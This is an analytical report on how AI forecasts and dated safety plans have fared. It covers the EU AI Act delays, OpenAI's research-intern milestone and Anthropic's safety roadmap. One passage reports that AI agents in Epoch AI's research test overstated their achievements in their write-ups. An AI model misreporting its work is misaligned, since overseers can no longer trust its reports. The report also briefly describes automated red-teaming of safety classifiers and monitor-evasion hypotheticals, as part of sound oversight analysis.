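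The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the calibre of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

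He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread percentages. On the S-shaped curve that test scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can rise quickly. Both errors are easy to make when drawing up a roadmap.

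But Todd's method exaggerates how often AI came early. He was writing in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. By October, a December forecast can already have proved too slow, but it can't prove too fast until January. In July, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in annualised revenue, when superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for December. Todd's overall count therefore needs redoing in the new year, though this bias does not explain the FrontierMath result, where AI came within three points of his 2030 forecast more than three years early. Mullins's study had the opposite problem, because it left out events that were still late.

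Company leaders were the exception in Todd's account because they tended to be too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. Only one of the five high-profile public predictions it had settled by August came true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Elon Musk's expectation of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they illustrate how a leader can be right about the trend and still miss the date.

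The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the next edition grades. The report has graded 69 of its own predictions made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were fully correct. The latest graded batch had the lowest share of hits, at two out of ten.

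The misses were errors of timing. In 2018, for example, the authors predicted that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked the prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which counted partial hits as half, they scored 75% on what companies would do and build, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. They mark their own work, but they publish a reason for every verdict and leave the original wording unchanged, so readers can check the scoring.

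### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's two dated targets are a harder case, because the company chose the dates, did the work and decided whether it had succeeded. In October 2025, Altman and Pachocki described the first target, an automated research intern, in several ways. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "plausible" for September 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) quotes his written summary, which says the company "may totally fail" to reach the goal. The Information reported that Pachocki made a "very specific prediction".

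Descriptions of the systems also varied. In Altman's summary, the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki described a system that could significantly accelerate researchers' work through massive computation. The automated researcher of March 2028 would complete large research projects independently. None of these statements included a test for whether the goal had been met. TechRadar reported that Altman had said the goal included defining what an automated researcher means, so the term was not yet defined.

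When OpenAI announced success in September 2026, it set the bar at well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. This is more specific about the kind of task than the October wording, and it is a fair description of what interns do. But it drops the requirement that the intern significantly speed up research, which is harder to meet and matters more for safety. OpenAI does write that its tools are "meaningfully accelerating" research, and presents this as an impression shared by many staff and consistent with its data.

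The main figure offered as evidence is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. This ratio measures effort, not results. An agent that runs for eight hours on something a person could do in one still counts as a full workday, as does an agent whose work is thrown away. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they had much more computing power too.

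Success rates are more relevant, and they generally rose between January and July. But people stepped in during more than half of even the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and only when it could find a clear outcome.

OpenAI acknowledged much of this, calling its measurements preliminary and saying it expected research as a whole to speed up by less than these figures. Judging by the published evidence, OpenAI probably met the intern milestone as defined in September, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it met the October definition. OpenAI could easily have avoided this doubt by writing the definition in October 2025 and naming someone else to apply it.

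An outside test the following month had less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the agents had never seen it. They could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

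This does not contradict OpenAI's announcement, because inventing a method without help is expected of the researcher planned for 2028, not of an intern who takes directions. The result also covers only one task and could easily look dated within months. Still, it suggests that the two milestones are further apart than the rising count of agent-workdays implies. The agents also overstated their achievements in their write-ups, which is worrying for any company that uses AI to judge the quality of AI research.

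### Which dates came early

The 2025 survey gives the cleanest count because every question had the same due date. Ten of its questions had a clear outcome. AI went further than the median forecaster expected on four (Cybench, OSWorld, revenue and the weapons risk level), less far on two (SWE-bench and public concern), and about as far as expected on the other four. Results therefore came early more often than late, but by a smaller margin than Todd's title implies.

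Whether AI has been early or late depends heavily on whose dates one uses. The same FrontierMath scores were far ahead of the forecasts Todd's panel made in 2025 but almost exactly matched those of the survey's respondents. Progress on SWE-bench was slower than both the survey and *AI 2027* had forecast, though *AI 2027* was deliberately written as a fast scenario.

Whether AI has kept to its forecast dates depends even more on what is measured. It has most often been early on problems whose answers a computer can check and on revenue, which exceeded the forecasts of the survey's respondents, the superforecasters and even *AI 2027*. That scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Predicted developments that depend on someone else acting, such as acquisitions, government policy and public concern, have most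 often come late. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

Work that AI does without supervision falls between these groups, and a roadmap for autonomy has to predict when it will arrive. Estimates of its progress have been the least stable, going from far behind schedule in February 2026 to five months ahead in November. If the AI Futures Project's current estimate is right, a system at least as capable as OpenAI's automated researcher will exist before March 2028, and safeguards timed for that month will come too late. Epoch AI's test suggests a later date. A company or government that has to choose would do better to prepare for the earlier date, because the worst outcome if it is wrong is that its safeguards go unused for a year or two.

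## Are rules and safeguards ready when plans say?

Preparing for an early arrival works only if people can finish the rules and safeguards in time. The European Union wrote dates for its rules on high-risk AI into law, then moved them days before the main date. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has met most of the safety targets that have fallen due, but its hardest ones are not due yet.

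### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses the law lists, such as biometrics, education and employment, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Companies selling such systems would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, transparency, robustness and human oversight. The oversight requirement is the most relevant to autonomy, because it makes companies design systems that a person can supervise.

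The Act sets out these requirements in general terms. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule, and governments had been slow to appoint the authorities to supervise the rules and the bodies to assess products. Companies therefore had a firm deadline, but much of what they needed from others to meet it was late.

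The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, tied the start of the rules to this missing support. Once support such as standards, common specifications or its own guidelines was available, the Commission would issue a decision. The rules would start six months after that decision for the listed uses and 12 months after it for products. If no decision came, they would start anyway on two backstop dates. This was an evidence gate, but it depended on help for companies rather than on the abilities or dangers of AI, so faster progress in AI would not have brought the rules forward.

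Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the backstop dates and removed the condition.

| Rules | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after support is available, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after support is available, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
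| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

For high-risk systems, the only practical difference between the two designs is that the rules can no longer start early. If the standards had been ready and the Commission had issued its decision on 1 December 2026, the rules for hiring software would have applied from 1 June 2027, six months sooner than they now will. If the standards had still been missing in June 2027, both designs would have led to the same date.

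### Why lawmakers preferred fixed dates

Most of the arguments for fixed dates were about planning. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential to legal certainty. Denmark agreed but also wanted guidance available at least six months before the rules applied. A spokesperson for the European Parliament told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the lawmakers hoped fixed dates would increase clarity and predictability.

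Industry was divided over whether the rules should start on fixed dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted the fixed dates. SMEunited, which represents smaller businesses, wanted the start to depend on standards and official guidance. Telecoms companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place. These positions make sense because a small company is less able to pay lawyers to interpret a general requirement, so it is more likely to need a standard that sets out what to do.

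The Commission's design also had a weakness that had little to do with planning. The Commission would have written some of the guidelines, judged whether the available support was good enough, and decided when the countdown to the rules taking effect began. Its proposal gave examples of what might count as support but set no test for how much was enough. Companies could have lobbied against the decision until it was made, and the backstop dates would have limited the resulting delay but not prevented it.

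Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay itself. BEUC, a consumer organisation, thought the changes went far beyond targeted modification. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Niestadt notes that not everyone accepted that description. The estimate leaves out how postponing rules on hiring and education affects job applicants and students.

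Fixed dates had broad support in Parliament. Two committees backed them by 101 votes to 9 because key standards might not be final by August 2026 (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament then backed them by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). In the final vote, 423 members voted in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

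The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the new dates to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Under Article 113, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, without conditions.

That certainty came late. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Finland had warned in February that adding new bans to the bill would push its adoption closer to August. Until the last week of July, careful companies had to prepare for a deadline that almost everyone expected to change. The old deadline had also been fixed in law, so companies can rely on a fixed date only if lawmakers are willing to keep it.

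In the roughly 23 months between August 2024 and July 2026, the start date of the rules for listed uses moved back 16 months, or about 0.7 months of delay per month elapsed. The rate for the product rules was about 0.5. Both rates are lower than ITER's, which is about one, but high for rules that needed no scientific breakthrough.

### What happens to systems released before the rules

The formal delay is 16 months, but it could last much longer for some systems. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start unless its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit is enough to qualify, so a company that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they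 change.

Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who calls this "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, points out that a hiring system released before the new date might stay outside the law indefinitely. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption. But the rule also gives companies a reason to release products before December 2027 and then argue that later changes are minor.

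Under the American laws on hazardous waste and civil drones, companies stayed restricted when the regulator was late. In Europe, by contrast, companies may keep selling high-risk AI while the rules are late, and may keep some of that freedom after the rules arrive.

The lawmakers could act faster when they wanted to. From 2 December 2026, little more than four months after publication, the same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave companies less time to start marking AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed. The high-risk rules are much more complicated than either measure, but political urgency clearly affected the dates too.

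The regulation does not guarantee that the standards will be ready for the new dates. The Commission is to ensure that support is in place "in due time", but only some of that support has a firm deadline. Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for products apply. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for listed uses apply, which is half the notice Denmark wanted. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies do not know how to follow and postponing them again.

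### Anthropic's roadmap and its log

Companies can set dates for their own safeguards without waiting for standards bodies or parliaments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped an earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally under some conditions. The new version introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic (2026) publishes dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, along with a log of changes. By 19 October the log had 12 entries.

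The roadmap gives two reasons for making the dates public. First, many of the goals need people in different departments to work together, and Anthropic hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function" that gets them to do so. Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect. Second, Anthropic wants other developers to copy the goals or publish their own, and wants policymakers and customers to know what to expect. Motorola's managers claimed much the same benefits for their roadmaps.

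Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of each former goal, so readers can compare the results with what the company first proposed. Anthropic has had 12 dated goals so far, counting the two security projects it chose in April as separate goals.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met three days early |
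| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met on time, announced on 2 April |
| Study of isolated networks, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met on time |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met on time |
| Checks that Claude follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired in October |
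| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met 87 days early |
| Proposal on outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| General security hardening | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

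Anthropic therefore met two goals early and three on time, moved one, and reworded and later retired another. Five are still open. The policy proposals count as on time because the document Anthropic (2026) published to meet the goal is dated June, although the log did not show the goal as met until 8 July.

The company met five of its seven goals, which is a good record by the standards of most roadmaps, but several of those five were easy. One was to write an internal report, another to begin some projects, and a third to publish policy proposals. Meeting them shows that the company can keep to a schedule it controls. It is much weaker evidence that working safeguards will be ready on time.

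The automated search for weaknesses is the most impressive result. Anthropic uses classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and pays outsiders to find ways around them. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that finds weaknesses at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It then compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks to months.

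Unlike OpenAI with its research intern, Anthropic had named this test in advance, but it still assessed the result itself. The result covered only biological weapons, whereas the goal also mentioned chemical ones. This safeguard may have come early because better AI can directly help to build it. The same progress will also improve attackers' tools.

### The isolated-network project

One of the ambitious security projects was to be a small imitation of a laboratory working under extreme security, with isolated computer networks, a few tightly controlled remote connections and physical protection to match. Its purpose was to learn what such a laboratory would need and how much the security would slow researchers down.

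On 2 April 2026 Anthropic set a date of 15 May for the first phase, an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September. It wanted to use the same people and resources for general security hardening, which it thought would do more for safety in the near term. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". In July Anthropic corrected the roadmap, which had mistakenly given the new date as 15 September.

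In October the company judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had built prototype environments, measured how much productivity fell when work was run in them, and listed the controls it would need. It had also begun using some of those controls day to day. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

Anthropic did more than the first phase required, since that phase called only for an inventory and an analysis and Anthropic also built prototypes. Measured against the wider project, the work is incomplete, because physical security was supposed to be included and is largely missing. Isolated networks do little to protect files from an intruder who can walk into the laboratory and copy them.

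The work was due 43 days after Anthropic set the date, but it took 181, about four times as long. The company attributes the delay to a change of priorities. Anthropic promises in its roadmap to try to avoid weakening goals "because we simply can't execute", so the reason matters, but outsiders cannot check it. The public version also omits details that might help attackers. Still, readers can see from the log that the date moved, when it moved and what Anthropic did not do, which is more than most companies that promised driverless cars disclosed.

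### Security in July, automated research from January

The general hardening that took priority consists of improvements to protect Anthropic's models and their training against theft and sabotage. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of these improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same roadmap, it says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

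If "early 2027" means January to March, the hardening could be finished three to six months after the capability arrives. The gap may be smaller, since "plausible" is weaker than "likely" and some improvements will be in place before July. Moving resources from the isolated networks was meant to speed up the hardening, but Anthropic has not brought its target date forward. In October it also added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the list of improvements.

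Theft is a particular worry at that point, because a stolen model that can do the work of a research team would help a rival or a hostile government far more than today's models would. The *AI 2027* forecasters thought that security was lagging behind capabilities even before they concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. If research speeds up but the security target stays at July 2027, security will fall further behind even if the company meets the target on time.

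The roadmap projects that "most" of its goals will be complete by the time research is automated. Its list of the safeguards expected by then omits the general hardening but includes monitoring of internal AI development, which is due on 1 January, and regular checks on Claude's alignment, which no longer have a date.

### Goals without dates

Anthropic removed that date when it retired its goal on Claude's constitution, a public document describing the principles it wants Claude to follow. The company had kept the document up to date and assessed its models against it. It had also used deliberately misaligned models to test its arguments about alignment, but less extensively than intended. A new process for checking samples of training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Stopping saves effort and is sensible if bad training data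 is common enough to appear in a sample, but it is less reassuring if bad data is rare, since a sample could miss it.

Before retiring the goal, Anthropic had changed its wording. In the February version, Anthropic promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. From July, the 90 days began when a model trained on the new text came into use. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it makes the deadline later, because Anthropic must train a model on the new text before using it. The revised promise still stands and is the roadmap's only current alignment goal. It sets a time limit for publication but no date by which anyone must show that Claude is safe.

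Anthropic also dropped data retention from its roadmap. Many customers pay for an arrangement in which the company keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished its report in March and decided in May not to set another dated goal. It had begun a major project on data retention and thought that "other internal processes" would be enough to keep the work moving.

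Internal deadlines may well be enough. But this weakens the general case for public dates, since the company could make the same argument about any important project. The argument also addresses only one of Anthropic's two reasons for public dates. An internal deadline may get departments to cooperate, but it cannot help customers and policymakers prepare, and they cannot tell whether anyone missed it.

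One of the newest goals is for Anthropic, by 15 January 2027, to either publish a proposal for governments on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Either would meet the goal, so failure is almost impossible. A deadline for making this decision could still be useful, but meeting it would not mean that any new safeguard existed.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and treats the roadmap as more plans that can change. That seems right. An older example shows how a missed date can lead to a looser rule. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in the log it has kept since its scaling policy's first version (Anthropic, 2023) that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late. The policy had required evaluations every three months, and the new version allowed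 six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. The three-day delay hardly mattered, and better tests may well be worth a longer wait, but models can improve a great deal in the extra three months.

### Deadlines for groups of companies and agencies

Anthropic chose its own goals, so its record may be better than that of companies or agencies working to someone else's timetable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. In March 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories (60%). The deadline only required publication, so a thin framework counted as much as a detailed one.

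US federal agencies did worse with legal requirements. In 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University examined whether agencies had done what two presidential orders and a law on AI required. They could confirm from public sources that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the requirements, though some agencies may have done the work without publishing it. An order from President Biden in October 2023 gave agencies new AI tasks with deadlines, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A change of government can therefore cancel a deadline before anyone knows whether agencies would have met it.

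The next deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

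The December deadline should be fairly easy to meet, since a company can contract an auditor in four weeks and may already have staff it can designate as a safety team. The January deadline is harder because someone has to decide what adequate controls are. As in Europe, the obligation comes before the standard. A month's delay would do little harm, but if the standards are much later than that, the auditors already hired will have no agreed minimum to check companies against.

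## Why do dated plans fail, and how does it show?

People miss dates even when they chose the dates themselves, understand the work and have nobody to impress. In what psychologists call the planning fallacy, people believe their current project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Plans also fail because promising an early date can win money, and because too many things have to be ready at once.

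### Honest optimism

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. That average leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, and about half the students missed even their worst-case date.

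In a second study, students were on average 74% sure of finishing a piece of schoolwork by the date they predicted, but they finished only 37% of it by then. They did much better when someone else set the deadline, and 81% met it. These students expected to finish a week before the deadline and finished about two days before it. This gives some support to fixed dates, though an essay is easier to finish on time than a technical standard.

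A third study suggests that the optimism comes from focusing on the plan and discounting past failures. Students thought aloud while predicting, and 71% of their thoughts were about how they would get the work done. Only 3% were about what might go wrong and 7% about past projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked about an earlier failure, students tended to blame something temporary, which gave them no reason to expect another.

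People who predicted when someone else would finish made the opposite mistake and gave dates that were too late. Todd found a similar split in AI forecasts, with company leaders too optimistic and outsiders expecting too little. Studies of students doing homework are weak evidence about AI companies, but the planning fallacy cannot explain why AI reached so many milestones before outsiders expected.

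### Optimism that wins funding

Some planners know that their dates are too early. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes "strategic misrepresentation", in which planners deliberately overstate benefits and understate costs so that their project is funded instead of a rival's. His main evidence is cost overruns, which averaged 44.7% for rail projects and 20.4% for roads, and the forecasts did not improve over 70 years. If poor data or crude models caused the errors, forecasts would be too high about as often as too low, and they would improve as the methods did.

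Schedules show the same pattern. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports that eight in ten large dams were late, with no sign that estimates had improved over time. *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) reports that nine in ten of the 122 NASA missions it covers were late. The average schedule overrun was 57.2%, and the median was 34.8%.

These figures are good evidence against random error but weaker evidence of lying, because most projects would also run late if planners were honestly optimistic, or if a funder always picked the shortest schedule from honest bids. *How to Solve Big Problems* attributes SpaceX's delays mostly to strategy, citing Elon Musk's habit of wildly optimistic forecasts. But the 15 SpaceX missions in the comparison overran by 39.8% on average, less than NASA's did, so the size of a delay doesn't reliably show the planner's motives.

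*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that the main bias is honest optimism in small projects that senior managers ignore, and deliberate optimism in large, prominent ones. These biases need different remedies. An honest planner needs better information, while a deliberately optimistic planner already has it and needs a reason to use it, such as a penalty for missing the date.

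In an AI roadmap, an early date for a capability can attract investors, and one for a safeguard can reassure customers and regulators. Early safeguard dates are more dangerous, because people may rely on a safeguard that does not exist yet. A company that wants to avoid regulation, however, has an incentive to describe a dangerous capability as further away than it is.

### One late step

A plan can be unrealistic even when the estimate for each step is reasonable. Suppose an AI agent may work unsupervised only once monitoring, security, testing, an outside audit, a legal standard and trained staff are all in place. If each is 80% likely to be ready on time and the delays are independent, the chance that all six are ready on time is 0.8^6, or about 26%. For an 80% chance that all six are ready on time, each would have to be about 96% likely.

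GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Congress's auditors, explains why the errors do not cancel out. The whole project can go ahead only when the last step is finished, so finishing the others early does not help. In a Coast Guard shipbuilding programme that GAO examined, 57 chains of work led to a single delivery milestone, but a programme review had identified only one risk. If each chain had been 99% likely to finish on time, the chance of all of them doing so would still have been only 56%.

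Delays often share a cause, which changes the chance that all the steps are on time. GAO recommends modelling a shared cause by assigning the same risk to every step it could affect. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shortage of security engineers that would delay all six steps. If each step is still 80% likely to be on time overall, its chance without the shortage is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. The chance that all six are on time is then 0.9 × (0.8/0.9)^6, or about 44%.

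A shared cause of delay makes it more likely that the whole plan is on time, but also far more likely that every step is late. The chance that all six steps are late is about one in 16,000 if the delays are independent, and about one in ten with the possible shortage. A company that counts on one safeguard to cover for another should therefore check whether both depend on the same people, supplier or budget.

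A dangerous capability, by contrast, arrives as soon as one developer succeeds. If six developers each have a 20% chance of building a certain system a year early, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. The real figure would be lower because developers share methods and buy similar chips, so their outcomes aren't independent. Even so, safeguards can tend to come late and capabilities early when the estimate for each step is unbiased.

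### Calculating a slip rate

Anyone can calculate a slip rate from a list of announcements and the dates they gave. The James Webb Space Telescope is a good example because NASA announced many launch dates for it.

| Announcement | Expected launch | Months since previous row | Months the launch moved | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | October 2018 | – | – | – |
| September 2017 | Spring 2019 | 21 | About 6 | 0.3 |
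| March 2018 | May 2020 or later | 6 | About 13 | 2.2 |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| July 2020 | October 2021 | 25 | 7 | 0.3 |
| September 2021 | December 2021 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 |

At a rate of 0.3, the launch was getting closer, but more slowly than planned. At a rate near one, it would have been getting no closer, as with ITER. A rate above one meant the launch was moving further away, as it did in 2018. In March of that year it was at least 26 months off, and three months later it was 33 months off. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021.

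Rates between two announcements vary a lot because managers often announce several problems at once. Scientific American reported that the September 2017 change came from problems assembling the spacecraft, and more trouble followed within months. A rate calculated over a year or more is safer to use. Over the six years from December 2015, the rate was about 0.5.

The slip rate also gives a late warning. It was only 0.3 in early 2018, but in February GAO reported that the telescope was unlikely to launch in 2019, according to Physics World's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope delayed yet again*. NASA postponed the launch the following month. In this case, auditors who examined the work predicted the delay better than anyone could have by following the trend. The date that NASA set in June 2018, on the advice of an independent board, slipped by only nine months over the next three and a half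 years, and the pandemic caused part of that slip.

*A Validation Study of the Performance Prediction Methodology* (Pelayo, 2019) describes a more detailed system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. An independent team counts a project's overdue milestones and compares this backlog with those of past missions at the same point. A backlog worse than those of 70% of past missions gets a red rating. The team also estimates the time remaining by assuming the project will keep its average pace so far, so a project that finished 30 milestones in 24 months and has 20 left would need another 16 months. Pelayo tested this method and a more sophisticated statistical one on five projects, and neither did well when managers suddenly replanned the work.

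A plan for autonomous AI needs two slip rates, one for the capability and one for its safeguards, because two rates that don't look alarming separately can together eliminate the margin between the dates. Suppose the safeguards are due six months before the capability. If the safeguards' date slips by 0.3 months every month and the capability's date moves earlier at the same rate, the margin shrinks by 0.6 months every month and is gone in ten months.

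The comparison has to use the same milestone and the same forecaster. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023−2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters, since a group's average can change just because different people answered.

### Warning signs

Most other warning signs are visible to an outsider who keeps old copies of the plan. Each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
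|---|---|---|
| The slip rate is rising | Compare the rate over successive years | A single accident |
| The owner rewords a milestone shortly before declaring it met | Judge the result by the oldest wording | The old wording was too vague to test |
| The owner grades its own result | Look for published data and a named outside judge | The evidence would help attackers |
| A goal disappears and nothing replaces it | Compare old and new editions goal by goal | The work is finished or has become routine |
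| A test gets easier as its date approaches | Apply both versions to the same system | The old test measured the wrong thing |
| Safeguards are due after the capability they are for | Compare their dates with the early end of the capability forecast | Temporary safeguards cover the gap |
| A capability arrives before its stage | Test current systems for abilities that later stages assume | Nobody can use it outside a secure test |

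Precise wording prevents some of these problems. *Bridging the Gap Between Agility and Planning* (Miranda, 2023) defines a milestone as a state that a project reaches, not an activity that it completes, and quotes two software engineers who wanted milestones "that cannot be fudged". "The monitor catches 95% of forbidden actions in a test that an outside laboratory designed" is much harder to fudge than "Begin testing the monitor". OpenAI's research intern had no such test in October 2025, so the company's own verdict on it settles little.

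Some of these signs are more serious than others. Rewording and self-grading make it hard to know whether a plan is working. When safeguards arrive late or capabilities arrive early, people may be in danger even if the owner is honest about the plan.

A capability that arrives early is also the easiest to miss, because people may start using it without any announcement. The company with the invoice agent might plan to let it work unsupervised in 2029. But if reviewers in 2027 approve every payment within two seconds, the agent is already working unsupervised. The company could check for this by planting a few false invoices and counting how many the reviewers catch.

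### Honest revision and concealed failure

A changed date alone does not show that someone is hiding a failure. In 2008 GAO surveyed managers of 180 large US government computing projects and found that about 48% of such projects had reset their official cost, schedule or performance goals. GAO accepted that resets can have valid reasons, but warned that they can also "mask cost overruns and schedule delays".

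Resetting a schedule is sometimes right, according to GAO's *The Change Process*, because when a project is far behind an unrealistic schedule, the existing delay can hide new problems that managers could still fix. But a reset normally erases the record of past delays, and GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* asks managers to consider whether the reset is worth losing that history. Anyone who publishes a roadmap can adopt new dates without losing the history by keeping the old ones on display, as Anthropic does in its log.

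The AI Futures Project does the same for forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates going back to 2018. Their forecasts have changed a great deal, but readers can see when, and the updates usually explain why. In August, for example, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to reflect that software improvements take effect only after further training, which made very fast progress less likely. A critic can dispute that reason, which is impossible when a date changes without explanation.

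Suppose a company has promised that its monitor will catch 95% of forbidden actions by 30 June, and in May the monitor catches 80%. An honest company would publish the 80%, keep the 95% test, move the date to December and delay any increase in the agent's freedom until then. A company hiding the failure might count actions flagged a day too late as caught, and announce success on time. Customers would be safer with the honest company, even though its slip rate would be worse.

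When a developer revises one date in a plan, the other dates are worth checking too. If it now expects a capability a year earlier but keeps the same dates for its safeguards, it has updated its forecast but not its plan. A roadmap that never changes is also suspicious in a field moving this fast, because its owner may have stopped looking at it.

### Learning from similar projects

The standard correction for optimistic dates is reference-class forecasting, which bases a forecast on how long similar projects took. In Flyvbjerg's three steps, the planner finds a group of comparable past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. The planner uses the details of the new project only to choose the group.

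Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who described the planning fallacy with Amos Tversky, worked on a school curriculum in Israel. His team's estimates of the time needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway, finishing eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

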